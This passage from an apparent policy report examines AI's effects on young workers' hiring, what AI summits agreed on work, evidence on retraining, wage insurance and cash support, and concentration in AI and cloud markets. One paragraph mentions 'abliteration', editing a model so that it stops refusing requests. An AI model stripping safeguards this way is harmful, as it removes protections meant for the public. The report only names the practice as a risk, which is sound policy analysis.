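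Both results can be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't unemployed, but payrolls include one fewer programmer. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2% lower than in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also consider the household survey too imprecise to track such a small group.

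The overall American job market was sluggish in late 2026. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000, as Carbonaro (2026) reported in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier. One reason was that more people had left the labour force, according to PBS News' *Economy 'closer to 1920s' than we should be comfortable with, economist warns* (2026). An economist quoted by Carbonaro said the country needs fewer new jobs than it used to because its workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed.

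A low unemployment rate does not rule out an effect of AI on jobs, because the effect may be showing up as slower hiring, as Irwin and Brown (2026) suggested in *1m+ missing jobs*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year and regarded a wave of AI layoffs as only delayed.

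On balance, the evidence points to a narrow effect, of uncertain size, on young people's chances of being hired, and not to general job loss. This matters for the choice of measures, because redundancy pay and retraining for dismissed staff do not help young people who never got a first job.

### What the summits produced

Three summit provisions deal with AI and work, and all of them rate as "studied or advised" on the coverage scale.

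| Provision | Who agreed to it | What they agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of observatories, Paris 2025 | Signers of the Paris Statement | Better shared knowledge of AI's effects on jobs | None |
| Reskilling principles and workforce playbook, New Delhi 2026 | Signers of the New Delhi Declaration | To take note of both documents | None |
| Usage data, New Delhi 2026 | AI companies | To publish anonymised statistics | The next summit, in Geneva in 2027 |

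#### The Paris network

The Paris Statement calls for a network of observatories "to better anticipate AI implications for workplaces, training and education", as published in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*. It also expresses hope that AI will improve productivity, skills and working conditions. It does not say what a government should do if an observatory finds that people are losing their jobs.

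The International Labour Organisation (the UN agency for work) and the OECD now run the network. It is a voluntary platform where public observatories, companies and non-profits share knowledge and try to make their methods comparable (Kumar, 2026, *AI@Work Labs*). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced that the country had joined.

One of the members, AI@Work Labs, is itself a network of five research groups, in France, the UK, Canada, Brazil and Poland, which began working together in February 2024, a year before the Paris summit. They study how people experience AI in particular workplaces, and they want to draw attention to employees who aren't managers, whose views rarely feature in debates about AI. Their first annual report, from January 2026, consists mainly of a review of existing research and a survey of the five groups about their own organisation and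 priorities. That is a reasonable way to start a research programme, but it does little to show how many people are losing work.

The French government held a conference on AI and work on 11 February 2026, a year after the summit. The programme, Ministères Sociaux's *L'IA & LE MONDE DU TRAVAIL* (2026), includes a session on the network's first year, with officials from Germany, Italy, Brazil and the UK among the speakers. The UK had refused to sign the Paris Statement, so countries could evidently take part in the network's work without endorsing the text that called for it. The OECD and the International Labour Organisation also presented studies on generative AI in small and medium-sized businesses and on AI in personnel management.

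The network may yet make national figures easier to compare, but so far the most detailed evidence on young workers has come from a university with access to a private company's payroll records.

#### The New Delhi playbook

In New Delhi, governments took note of "voluntary guiding principles for reskilling in the age of AI" and a playbook on workforce development. Both appear under the heading "Human Capital" in the official text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The signers described the skills people need to benefit from AI and encouraged countries to cooperate on training, but they did not mention job losses.

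The declaration has gained endorsers since the summit. The ministry now lists 92: 90 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, plus the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. Endorsing governments do not have to report whether they have used any of the advice.

#### The companies' data

The companies' promise is more specific. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers made it, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group. They promised to publish their findings by the next summit and to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, an earlier international initiative. The journalist Sumit Kumar (2026) reported in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that they can release the statistics themselves or through international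 collaborations. The deadline has not passed, so nobody can yet say that a company has broken the promise.

The promise changed little for some of the companies, though it may matter more for those that have published less. Anthropic had published at least three editions of its index before the summit, and it published another in April 2026. The 2026 edition of the Report, which came out the same month as the summit, already contained Microsoft's estimates of AI adoption by country and a breakdown of what people use ChatGPT for.

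Such data can be useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on the Anthropic index to test whether young people lose out mainly where AI replaces workers. But a company's records show what its users ask for, not whether anyone loses a job. To find that out, researchers have to link the records to data on employment, wages or hiring, a step Bengio and colleagues called difficult. One company's users are also not typical of all AI users, and the company itself decides how to classify their conversations.

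### What countries do on their own

National governments have concentrated on skills. The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, has collected examples in a compendium on the Canadian government's website. Canada has a Future Skills Centre, and the UK has an AI Skills Hub and an agency, Skills England. These analyse what skills employers need or offer training and tools. Countries are also adapting their systems of professional qualifications to AI, as France did in a decree of June 2025.

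Some of these bodies reappear in the international texts. LaborIA, which the compendium lists among France's measures, is one of the five groups in AI@Work Labs. The French labour ministry and the research institute Inria founded LaborIA in 2021 to study how AI changes work and to run workplace experiments. The Paris network therefore connects work that governments were already paying for, at least in part. These programmes go further than anything in the summit texts because governments run and fund them. However, they help people benefit from AI, and a training centre does not replace the income of someone who has lost a job. It is also uncertain whether retraining helps displaced workers at all.

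### What companies spend and what they advocate

Individual companies announced their own training plans in New Delhi. Microsoft committed to train 20 million Indian workers in AI by 2028. OpenAI announced that it would train 100,000 developers and students with Indian universities and management schools.

Microsoft's pledge has a named party, a number and a date, which is more than any government offered on work at the summits. It still rates only as "studied or advised" for job losses, because Microsoft promised nothing for people AI has put out of work. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the training, since people who learn to use AI at work may become its customers.

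Much larger sums went into infrastructure. At the same summit, Microsoft repeated its plan to invest $50 billion by 2030 in AI infrastructure across the Global South. This may create jobs in construction and elsewhere, but it is an investment in the company's own business, so counting it as money spent on workers would be misleading.

Economic research is a smaller expense. Anthropic pays for its Economic Index and lets outside economists use the results, including some that may be awkward for an AI company, such as the link between automation and fewer jobs for young people.

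In July 2026, the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a call for better institutions, Fortune (2026) reported. Such a call, whether from a company or its chief economist, may influence a government, but it does not commit the company to pay for anything.

### The economists' statement

That call was a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. It appeared on 13 July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, who also led the payroll study, organised it with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

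The statement is four sentences long, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The signers warned that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. They thought this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in a much shorter time, and could bring both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. The word "could" allowed economists with very different forecasts to sign.

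*We Must Act Now* (2026), as published by MIT's Stone Center, asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of powerful AI and to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" towards complementing people.

The second request relies on the distinction between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. If governments could encourage the first kind, they might protect jobs without giving up productivity gains. But Bengio and colleagues had pointed out a few months earlier that it is often hard to predict which kind a new system will be. Much depends on how employers use it. The same model that helps an experienced accountant take on more clients may let another firm do without its trainees.

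Yoshua Bengio was among the signers. He could not recommend policies as chair of the Report, but he could do so under his own name. Korinek, who was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He said societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

This is the evidence dilemma again, and the signers clearly preferred to act early. But they did not say which institutions they had in mind or propose a particular tax, benefit or law.

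## Is it known which measures protect displaced workers?

Researchers know of some measures that help displaced workers, people who lose their jobs because an employer closes, shrinks or automates their work. In randomised trials, some training courses for a single industry raised earnings for years. An American scheme that topped up the pay of older workers got them back to work sooner. General retraining has a weaker record. None of these measures has yet been tested in large-scale job losses from AI.

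The Report's experts were more skeptical and saw "little evidence about which interventions effectively protect workers" during technological change. The 2026 edition called the results of retraining studies mixed, which fits the research better.

### What a lost job costs

Workers who lose their jobs can earn 5% to 30% less for as long as 20 years, and lower pay is only part of the harm. A study cited in the Report found that someone with a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying in a normal year has a 3 or 4 in 1,000 chance in the year after dismissal, and that the risk stays 10% to 15% higher in each of the next 20 years. Other studies link job loss to depression, suicide and alcohol-related disease, and to less education for the workers' children.

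Suppose a worker on $50,000 a year loses her job and earns 15% less in the next one. She loses $7,500 a year, or $150,000 over 20 years. At a discount rate of 3%, which gives less weight to later income, the loss is worth about $112,000 today. Without discounting, the 20-year loss would be $50,000 with a 5% pay cut and $300,000 with a 30% cut. These figures exclude the pay she loses while unemployed.

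Per Scholas, a US non-profit, trains people on low incomes for jobs in information technology. The course costs about $8,000 per person, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). In a ten-year trial, people with access to it earned about $42,000 more in total than people without. The worker in the example loses $75,000 over ten years, so a gain of $42,000 would make up a little over half of her loss.

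But she probably would not gain that much. The people in the trial were unemployed or in low-wage jobs, and those without access to the course later earned about $26,000 a year on average. An entry-level job in IT support pays more than that, but not more than $50,000.

### General retraining

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 207 studies of programmes that offer unemployed people training, help with job hunting or a subsidised job. In the first year after a programme, participants were typically 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to be employed than they would have been without it. The effect grew to between 3 and 5 points in the second year and between 5 and 12 points after that. For comparison, American men with a two- or three-year college degree are about 10 points more likely to work than men who only finished high school.

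Training had larger effects in later years, while help with job hunting worked about equally well early and late. Subsidised public-sector jobs had little effect at any point and sometimes did harm. Older workers and young people both gained less than average, which is discouraging because the clearest signs of AI's effects in employment data so far concern the young.

*Labour market effects of training programmes in the EU* (Di Pietro, 2025) draws on 103 studies of programmes that ran between 1980 and 2020. The average programme was moderately effective, and more so in the longer term.

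These studies rarely include costs. They also compare participants with non-participants, so they miss any harm to other jobseekers. If a retrained cashier gets an office job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant, the study records a success, although no more people are working than before.

The United States may have a worse record than other rich countries. Older randomised trials there found no significant improvement in employment or earnings, according to the research review in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026). Jacobs and Canedy also examined about 23 million periods of participation in the country's main programme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. Only about 5% of these periods included any training, and the rest involved lighter help, such as careers advice. Where the records were complete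 enough to tell, 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

Jacobs and Canedy measured exposure to automation by how routine a person's tasks were. Of the people who received training, 76% earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% to work with fewer routine manual ones. Among people without training, the share was about 22%. The researchers called this a slight increase, although the rise from 22% to 39% looks fairly large. They also doubted that the training had caused most of the wage gains, because people often sign up just after their earnings have dropped, and many would have recovered anyway.

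The records overstate the programme's success, because Jacobs and Canedy could only assess people who had found work again. Apprenticeships were associated with the best outcomes, but they made up just 2% of the training in 2023–24.

#### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

Whether work is routine is a good guide to whether older software could automate it, but AI can also do much work that isn't routine. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) used records from the same American programme to study exposure to AI directly. It paired each of about 108,000 trainees with a similar jobseeker who had received only job-hunting help. Former customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were common among the most exposed trainees.

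Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their counterparts, in 2010 dollars. Those who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040, or 29% less. In the revised version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), the gain for exposed workers rises from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into occupations less exposed to AI.

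The findings of Hyman and colleagues are the most encouraging evidence on AI and retraining so far. Their study covered only trainees and compared them with similar people, whereas most of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's records had no training. The two sets of findings therefore do not necessarily conflict, although they appear to.

Caseworkers decided who got training, so the trainees may have been more motivated or more capable than their counterparts in ways that the records don't show. The researchers could follow earnings for only three quarters after the programme, which is too short to know whether the gains last. In the original version, the gains came mainly from years when employers were struggling to find staff, so a jobseeker whose occupation is disappearing during a hiring slump may not do as well.

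### Training for one industry

Per Scholas offers sectoral training, in which a provider focuses on one industry, designs the course with help from local employers, screens applicants and helps graduates find jobs. Two trials at Per Scholas that assigned places at random among suitable applicants provide some of the best evidence on any kind of retraining.

The first trial had 443 participants. In its second year, people given a place earned 32% more than the control group, although they had earned less while they were in class. The longer trial enrolled 700 people between 2011 and 2013. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the long-term follow-up, reported that the treatment group was still earning over $5,000 a year more than the control group in the seventh and eighth years. In the ninth and tenth years, the difference was between $2,000 and $2,500, which is small enough that it could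 be due to chance. The earlier gains may have faded, but estimates also become less precise over a long period.

From the fifth year on, the trained group was no more likely to have a job than the control group, but its members earned more because their jobs paid better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports earnings gains of 12% to 34% across trials of such programmes. In the programmes it examines more closely, the gains came from people moving into higher-paying industries and occupations.

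Other providers have had similar success:

- Project QUEST in San Antonio, Texas, supports adults on low incomes through full-time courses. They earned $5,726 a year more than the control group in the ninth year, and $4,616 more in the eleventh, though the later figure is less certain (Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial*).
- Year Up trains 18- to 24-year-olds for jobs in IT and finance. In a trial with 2,544 people in eight locations, it raised earnings in the seventh year by $8,251, or 30%, according to Arnold Ventures' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2026), a page that covers both programmes.

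The Year Up result is especially relevant to AI, since it concerns young people at the start of their careers.

Not every provider succeeds. The longer Per Scholas trial was part of WorkAdvance, which tested the same approach at four organisations. Per Scholas, the most experienced of the four, did best. In the early results, a Brooklyn provider that trained people for environmental clean-up work did not raise earnings. MDRC's *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* found that benefits eventually exceeded costs at all four sites, but cautioned that some sectoral programmes do not raise employment or earnings.

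Per Scholas turns away applicants who seem unlikely to finish and those who could easily find a job without help. If a government copied the model but opened it to everyone, it would have to teach both groups, and the average gain would probably be smaller.

### Wage insurance

When a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, wage insurance pays part of the difference. A US scheme for workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade covered up to half of the difference for up to two years. The worker in the example, whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,500, could have received $3,750 a year if she was old enough.

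The age limit of 50 allowed researchers to measure the effect without a trial. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms to compare people who lost their jobs shortly before and shortly after turning 50, since the two groups were otherwise much alike. Rules for other benefits, notably disability insurance, also change at 50. To remove that influence, the researchers subtracted the change at the same age among workers the government had turned down for the trade programme.

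Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years. This advantage had disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers slightly too young to qualify, who had earned $68,630. Most of the extra earnings came from returning to work sooner, by about three months on average. The scheme cost the government nothing overall, because workers paid more tax and claimed less in unemployment benefits.

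Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the subsidy led people to take jobs with lower pay or worse employers. It also did not help workers move into growing industries, which some supporters had hoped it would do.

The workers under 50 had access to training and extended unemployment benefits, so the study measured how much better people do when they can choose wage insurance instead. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, found that wage insurance and the training and extended benefits may have had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings in Virginia.

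It is uncertain how well the results apply to people much younger than 50 or to other schemes. A Canadian trial with a more generous subsidy had modest effects. Few people claimed the subsidy, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. *Wage Insurance* (2024), an article by the researchers on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, raised the concern that employers might offer lower wages if many applicants had wage insurance, because the government would make up part of the difference. The researchers also did not know whether the scheme reduces deaths after job loss.

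Wage insurance also requires a previous wage and a new job, so it pays nothing to a graduate who has never been hired or to someone who finds no work.

### Cash payments and shorter hours

Guaranteed income is regular cash paid to people whether or not they work, to spend as they like. In one American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Recipients also earned about $1,500 a year less, excluding the payments, and did not find better jobs.

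Even so, the $12,000 a year in cash left them far better off, and it is more than the $7,500 a year that the worker in the example loses. But the trial did not select people who had just lost a job, so it can't show whether cash would prevent the long-term fall in wages or the rise in deaths among displaced workers. It suggests that recipients don't use the money to train for better work, at least within three years.

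Job-retention schemes try to prevent dismissals. In Germany's *Kurzarbeit* (short-time work), an employer with too little work cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some workers, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied the Italian equivalent and found that firms in the scheme cut hours considerably but kept more people on. When a firm's problems were permanent, however, the subsidy held back workers who could have moved to more productive firms.

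This is a serious drawback if AI causes the job losses. A car factory may need all its workers again when a recession ends, but an insurer whose software processes claims will probably not need its clerks back. Short-time work would only postpone their dismissal. The delay could still be useful if the clerks spent their free hours training for other work.

### Why past results may not apply to AI

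A course only helps if the job it leads to continues to exist. In the longer trial, Per Scholas trained people for jobs such as help-desk technician, and nearly all of the gains came before ChatGPT was released. Someone starting the same course today can't count on help desks needing beginners for another eight years. Among trained participants in the American programme that Jacobs and Canedy studied, the most common new occupation was driving heavy trucks, at 16%, which several companies are also trying to automate.

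AI may also affect many industries at once, but most trials measure what happens when a few hundred people retrain in a large city where other employers are still hiring. If bookkeepers, translators and call-centre staff all look for new careers in the same year, many may choose the same few growing occupations, such as nursing. VoxDev, a website on development economics, has reported that large government training programmes raise employment by 2 percentage points or less, half the average for training programmes. One possible reason is that many people with the same new skills compete for a fixed number of jobs.

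Researchers disagree about whether training works in a weak job market. Card and colleagues found larger effects in recessions, especially short ones, while Hyman and colleagues found that trainees gained most when workers were scarce. Neither result settles the question for AI, because old jobs often return after a recession, while jobs lost to AI may not.

Not everyone in an exposed occupation would need help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* combines exposure to AI with an index of how well workers could cope with changing jobs. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million were better able to cope than the median worker. Another 3.3 million were highly exposed and poorly placed to cope, so a government with a limited budget could start with them.

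#### Income support without a forecast

Given this uncertainty, a good argument for income support is that it does not depend on predicting which jobs will survive. Hyman and colleagues pointed out that retraining requires foresight about where and in which industries jobs will grow. If a government expects translators to lose their jobs and they don't, it pays them no unemployment benefit, but if it has already retrained them, it can't recover the cost. Wage insurance has part of the same advantage, because the worker has to find a new job but officials don't have to predict which one.

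The advantage depends on how a government writes the rules. The American trade programme covered workers only if officials had attributed their dismissal to trade. Proving that AI had caused a dismissal would be much harder, and proving that it had caused a company to stop hiring would be harder still. A benefit for everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would remove the need to prove why they were dismissed, but it would not help people who were never hired.

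Income support replaces pay while it lasts, but it doesn't give anyone a new career. It is also unclear how much of the harm to health comes from losing money and how much from losing the job itself. The cost of support rises with the number of people out of work, and if AI shifts income from wages to profits, a country that relies on payroll taxes would collect less revenue to cover it.

### What governments could adopt now and what needs a trial

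Governments have strong enough evidence to act on some of these measures now, though usually for a narrower group of workers than AI might affect.

| Measure | Reasonable to adopt now | Needs a trial |
|---|---|---|
| General retraining | More apprenticeships and courses run with employers | Courses for mid-career office workers |
| Training for one industry | Expansion of providers with good trial results | New providers, other cities, jobs that AI is changing |
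| Wage insurance | Schemes for displaced workers aged about 50 | Younger workers; schemes large enough to affect wages |
| Cash payments | Temporary income support after job loss | Effects on displaced workers' later wages and health |
| Short-time work | Use in temporary downturns | Reduced hours combined with training |

By this standard, the voluntary reskilling principles that governments took note of in New Delhi address only part of the problem. Training can work, but the results depend heavily on who runs it and who it serves. The evidence for wage insurance is at least as good as the evidence for most retraining.

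Governments could run these trials before AI puts large numbers of people out of work. Companies already dismiss people every year for other reasons, and a labour ministry could offer wage insurance to some of them by lottery and compare their earnings and health with those of the rest. The benefits of training often take two or three years to appear, so a government that starts only once mass job losses have begun would get its results after many of the affected workers had needed the help.

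## What has been agreed about dependence on a few AI companies?

Governments at the AI summits have not agreed on any specific measure to reduce dependence on a few AI companies. At the 2025 Paris summit, they named market concentration as something to avoid, but later summit texts don't mention it. Competition authorities and financial regulators have done more under their own laws, though mostly about cloud companies.

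The Report puts two risks, market concentration and single points of failure, under one heading. Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies control a market, which can let them set prices and decide how a technology develops. A single point of failure is a part whose failure disrupts the whole system. The two often occur together but call for different measures. If a court split the leading AI developer into three companies, every bank in a country might still buy the best of the three models, and one bug in it could disrupt all the banks. Requiring every bank to keep a second supplier ready would reduce the harm from an outage, but the largest developers could remain just as rich and influential.

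The narrower 2026 edition has no section on either risk. It covers only two systemic risks, labour-market disruption and threats to human autonomy.

### Why a few companies dominate

A developer has to spend heavily before it earns any revenue. The estimated cost of training a leading model rose from $930 for the original Transformer in 2017 to $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Skilled staff and large datasets are expensive too. These costs keep out most start-ups and most poorer countries.

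Once a model exists, each further answer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Suppose two developers each spend $300 million on a model and then one cent on every answer. The first sells 100 billion answers, so its development costs come to 0.3 cents per answer and its total cost to 1.3 cents. The second sells three billion answers, so its total cost is 11 cents per answer. If both charged five cents, the first would make a large profit and the second could not cover its costs, even though the two models are equally good.

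Companies with many users also collect more usage data, which they can train their next models on. Better models attract more users, who supply more data.

The fourth advantage is control of computing. A developer without its own data centres has to rent them, often from a company that sells competing models. The Report's experts found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled 67% of cloud computing. Using data from the market analyst Synergy Research Group, Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that their share was 61% by the third quarter of 2026.

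That apparent drop is probably not a real one. In the notes to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*, the company disclosed that it had changed how it counts Microsoft's business, so the older 67% may not be comparable. The later figures, including those in TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*, show a share that has hardly moved in a market that has more than doubled:

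| Third quarter of | Share of the three largest | Worldwide spending | Spending that went to the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61% | $68 billion | about $41 billion |
| 2024 | 62% | about $84 billion | about $52 billion |
| 2025 | 63% | $107 billion | about $67 billion |
| 2026 | 61% | $168 billion | about $102 billion |

Within the group, Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% in the last year, and Google's rose from 13% to 16%. Two AI developers entered the top ten for the first time. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, had 3%, and Anthropic had 2%. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

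The three largest cloud companies hold 61% of the worldwide market, but the market is not highly concentrated by a measure economists often use, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index adds up the squares of all companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The three largest companies contribute 1,293 (26² + 19² + 16²), and all the others together add less than 100. US merger guidelines from 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. National markets can be more concentrated. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British customers' cloud spending. Even at 30% each, those two alone would bring the index to 1,800.

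Cloud shares are also only a rough guide to AI, because they include website hosting, payroll databases and much else. The index does not measure how hard it is for a customer to leave a provider.

### Do downloadable models reduce the dependence?

The main evidence against lasting concentration comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If an open model is nearly as good as the best closed one, no developer can charge much more than it costs to run the open model.

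Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

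The gap has not shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out in November. By December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed. Raschka also noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

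Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026. The gap in scores was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

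Customers use open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. It also said that competition for customers now extended beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla promotes open software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the independent measurements lead to a similar one.

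Open-weight models therefore limit what the leading developers can charge, at least for customers who can wait a few months for the same quality. They do much less to reduce the concentration of computing power. Companies that download Kimi K3.1 Pro still need powerful chips to run it, and many will rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The best American open-weight model also comes from the largest cloud company.

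The competition that open-weight models provide also depends on companies continuing to release them and on governments allowing it. In the six weeks before Mozilla's September edition, a large American developer resumed publishing open-weight models, and officials in Washington debated a ban but decided against it.

### Are fewer developers easier to supervise?

Some concentration could help safety. A government can post inspectors at five companies but not at five hundred. A closed model's developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released", as Bengio and colleagues put it, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. The Report's experts also described pressure to release models before testing is finished, which may ease with fewer competitors.

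The argument is sound for inspection, but only if the government actually inspects. A few unsupervised companies can make the same mistake as a hundred, and each mistake reaches more people. The Report's experts also warned that a few companies or governments could use general-purpose AI for manipulation, censorship and control. Large companies have more money for lobbying, and a government that relies on one developer's models for its own work may hesitate to penalise that developer.

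The measured lags also limit what a government can achieve by supervising a few companies. If an open-weight model matches the best closed ones after three to seven months, supervising only the leading developers gains about that much time before anyone can download a model of similar ability. That is enough time to fix some of the security holes a new model finds, but it does not stop the ability from spreading.

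The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (November 2026), also known as the Paris Call, addresses this conflict. In the version that the Government of the Netherlands published, developers acknowledged the risk posed by people who strip safeguards from models, including by "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing requests. They also wanted to preserve "the benefits of open-weight development" for research, innovation and safety, but did not say how to do so while reducing that risk.

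### What the summit texts contain

The Paris Statement of February 2025 deals with market concentration in one phrase. The signers listed among their priorities conditions for innovation and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development", in the version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada. A comma seems to be missing after "concentration", since without it the phrase covers only concentration that drives industrial recovery and development.

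The list of actions that follows includes none on competition. The closest is the platform for public interest AI, which could give some users an alternative to commercial models if it grows large enough. But the signers did not present it as a remedy for concentration, and they did not ask any competition authority to investigate or report back.

A year later, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18)* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, did not address the subject. Its full text contains neither "concentration" nor "competition". The signers wanted AI to be affordable and widely available, and they praised open-source applications as a way to spread AI across sectors. Cheap access does not reduce dependence, however. For example, a country whose schools all get free use of one American model has excellent access to AI but depends entirely on one supplier.

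The New Delhi text contains the word "resilient" several times. Signers took note of a "Playbook on Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure", which they called a reference resource. The playbook appears in a passage about energy, infrastructure and natural resources that does not mention many users relying on the same model.

The companies' promises do not address this dependence, and no company has promised to limit its own market power. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul cover severe risks from a company's own models. The two New Delhi pledges concern data on how people use AI and tests in more languages, as ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) and Nolan reported. The usage data might show which industries rely on a given model, if the companies broke it down by industry.

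The Paris Declaration of November 2026 comes closest to dealing with single points of failure. Its signers called rapid alert systems "essential to prevent cascading systemic risks" and committed to sharing information and early warnings, but they undertook only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. A hospital warned of a dangerous fault in its AI system would also need something to use instead.

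Another part of the declaration could cause the problem. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, which makes sense if the model is out of control. But if thousands of organisations depend on that model, shutting it down stops all of them at once. The signers did not require developers to warn their customers or help them prepare for this.

| Document | Market concentration | Single points of failure |
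|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Absent | Absent |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Named | Absent |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Absent | Absent |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | Absent | Absent |
| Paris Declaration (Paris Call), November 2026 | Absent | Studied or advised |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has raised the issue, warning in a speech published on the UN website that AI's power "sits in the hands of a few".

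### What competition authorities have done

Outside the summits, competition authorities issued a joint statement on generative AI in July 2024. The signers were the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Department of Justice, the European Commission and the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). They worried that a few companies might control scarce inputs such as chips, that companies already powerful in other digital markets might extend that power to AI, and that partnerships might let large firms steer smaller ones. They set out three principles (fair dealing, interoperability and choice) and left each authority to make its own decisions. The statement created no new duties, but its signers, unlike the diplomats at the summits, enforce laws that already let them challenge mergers and illegal monopolies.

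In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, covering Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff thought this could make it harder for a developer to change supplier and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. The study did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

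The CMA looked at five such deals and did not block any:

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained enough influence for a merger review |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | The CMA reviewed the deal and found no substantial harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' market shares were too small |
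| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained enough influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not moved on to controlling it |

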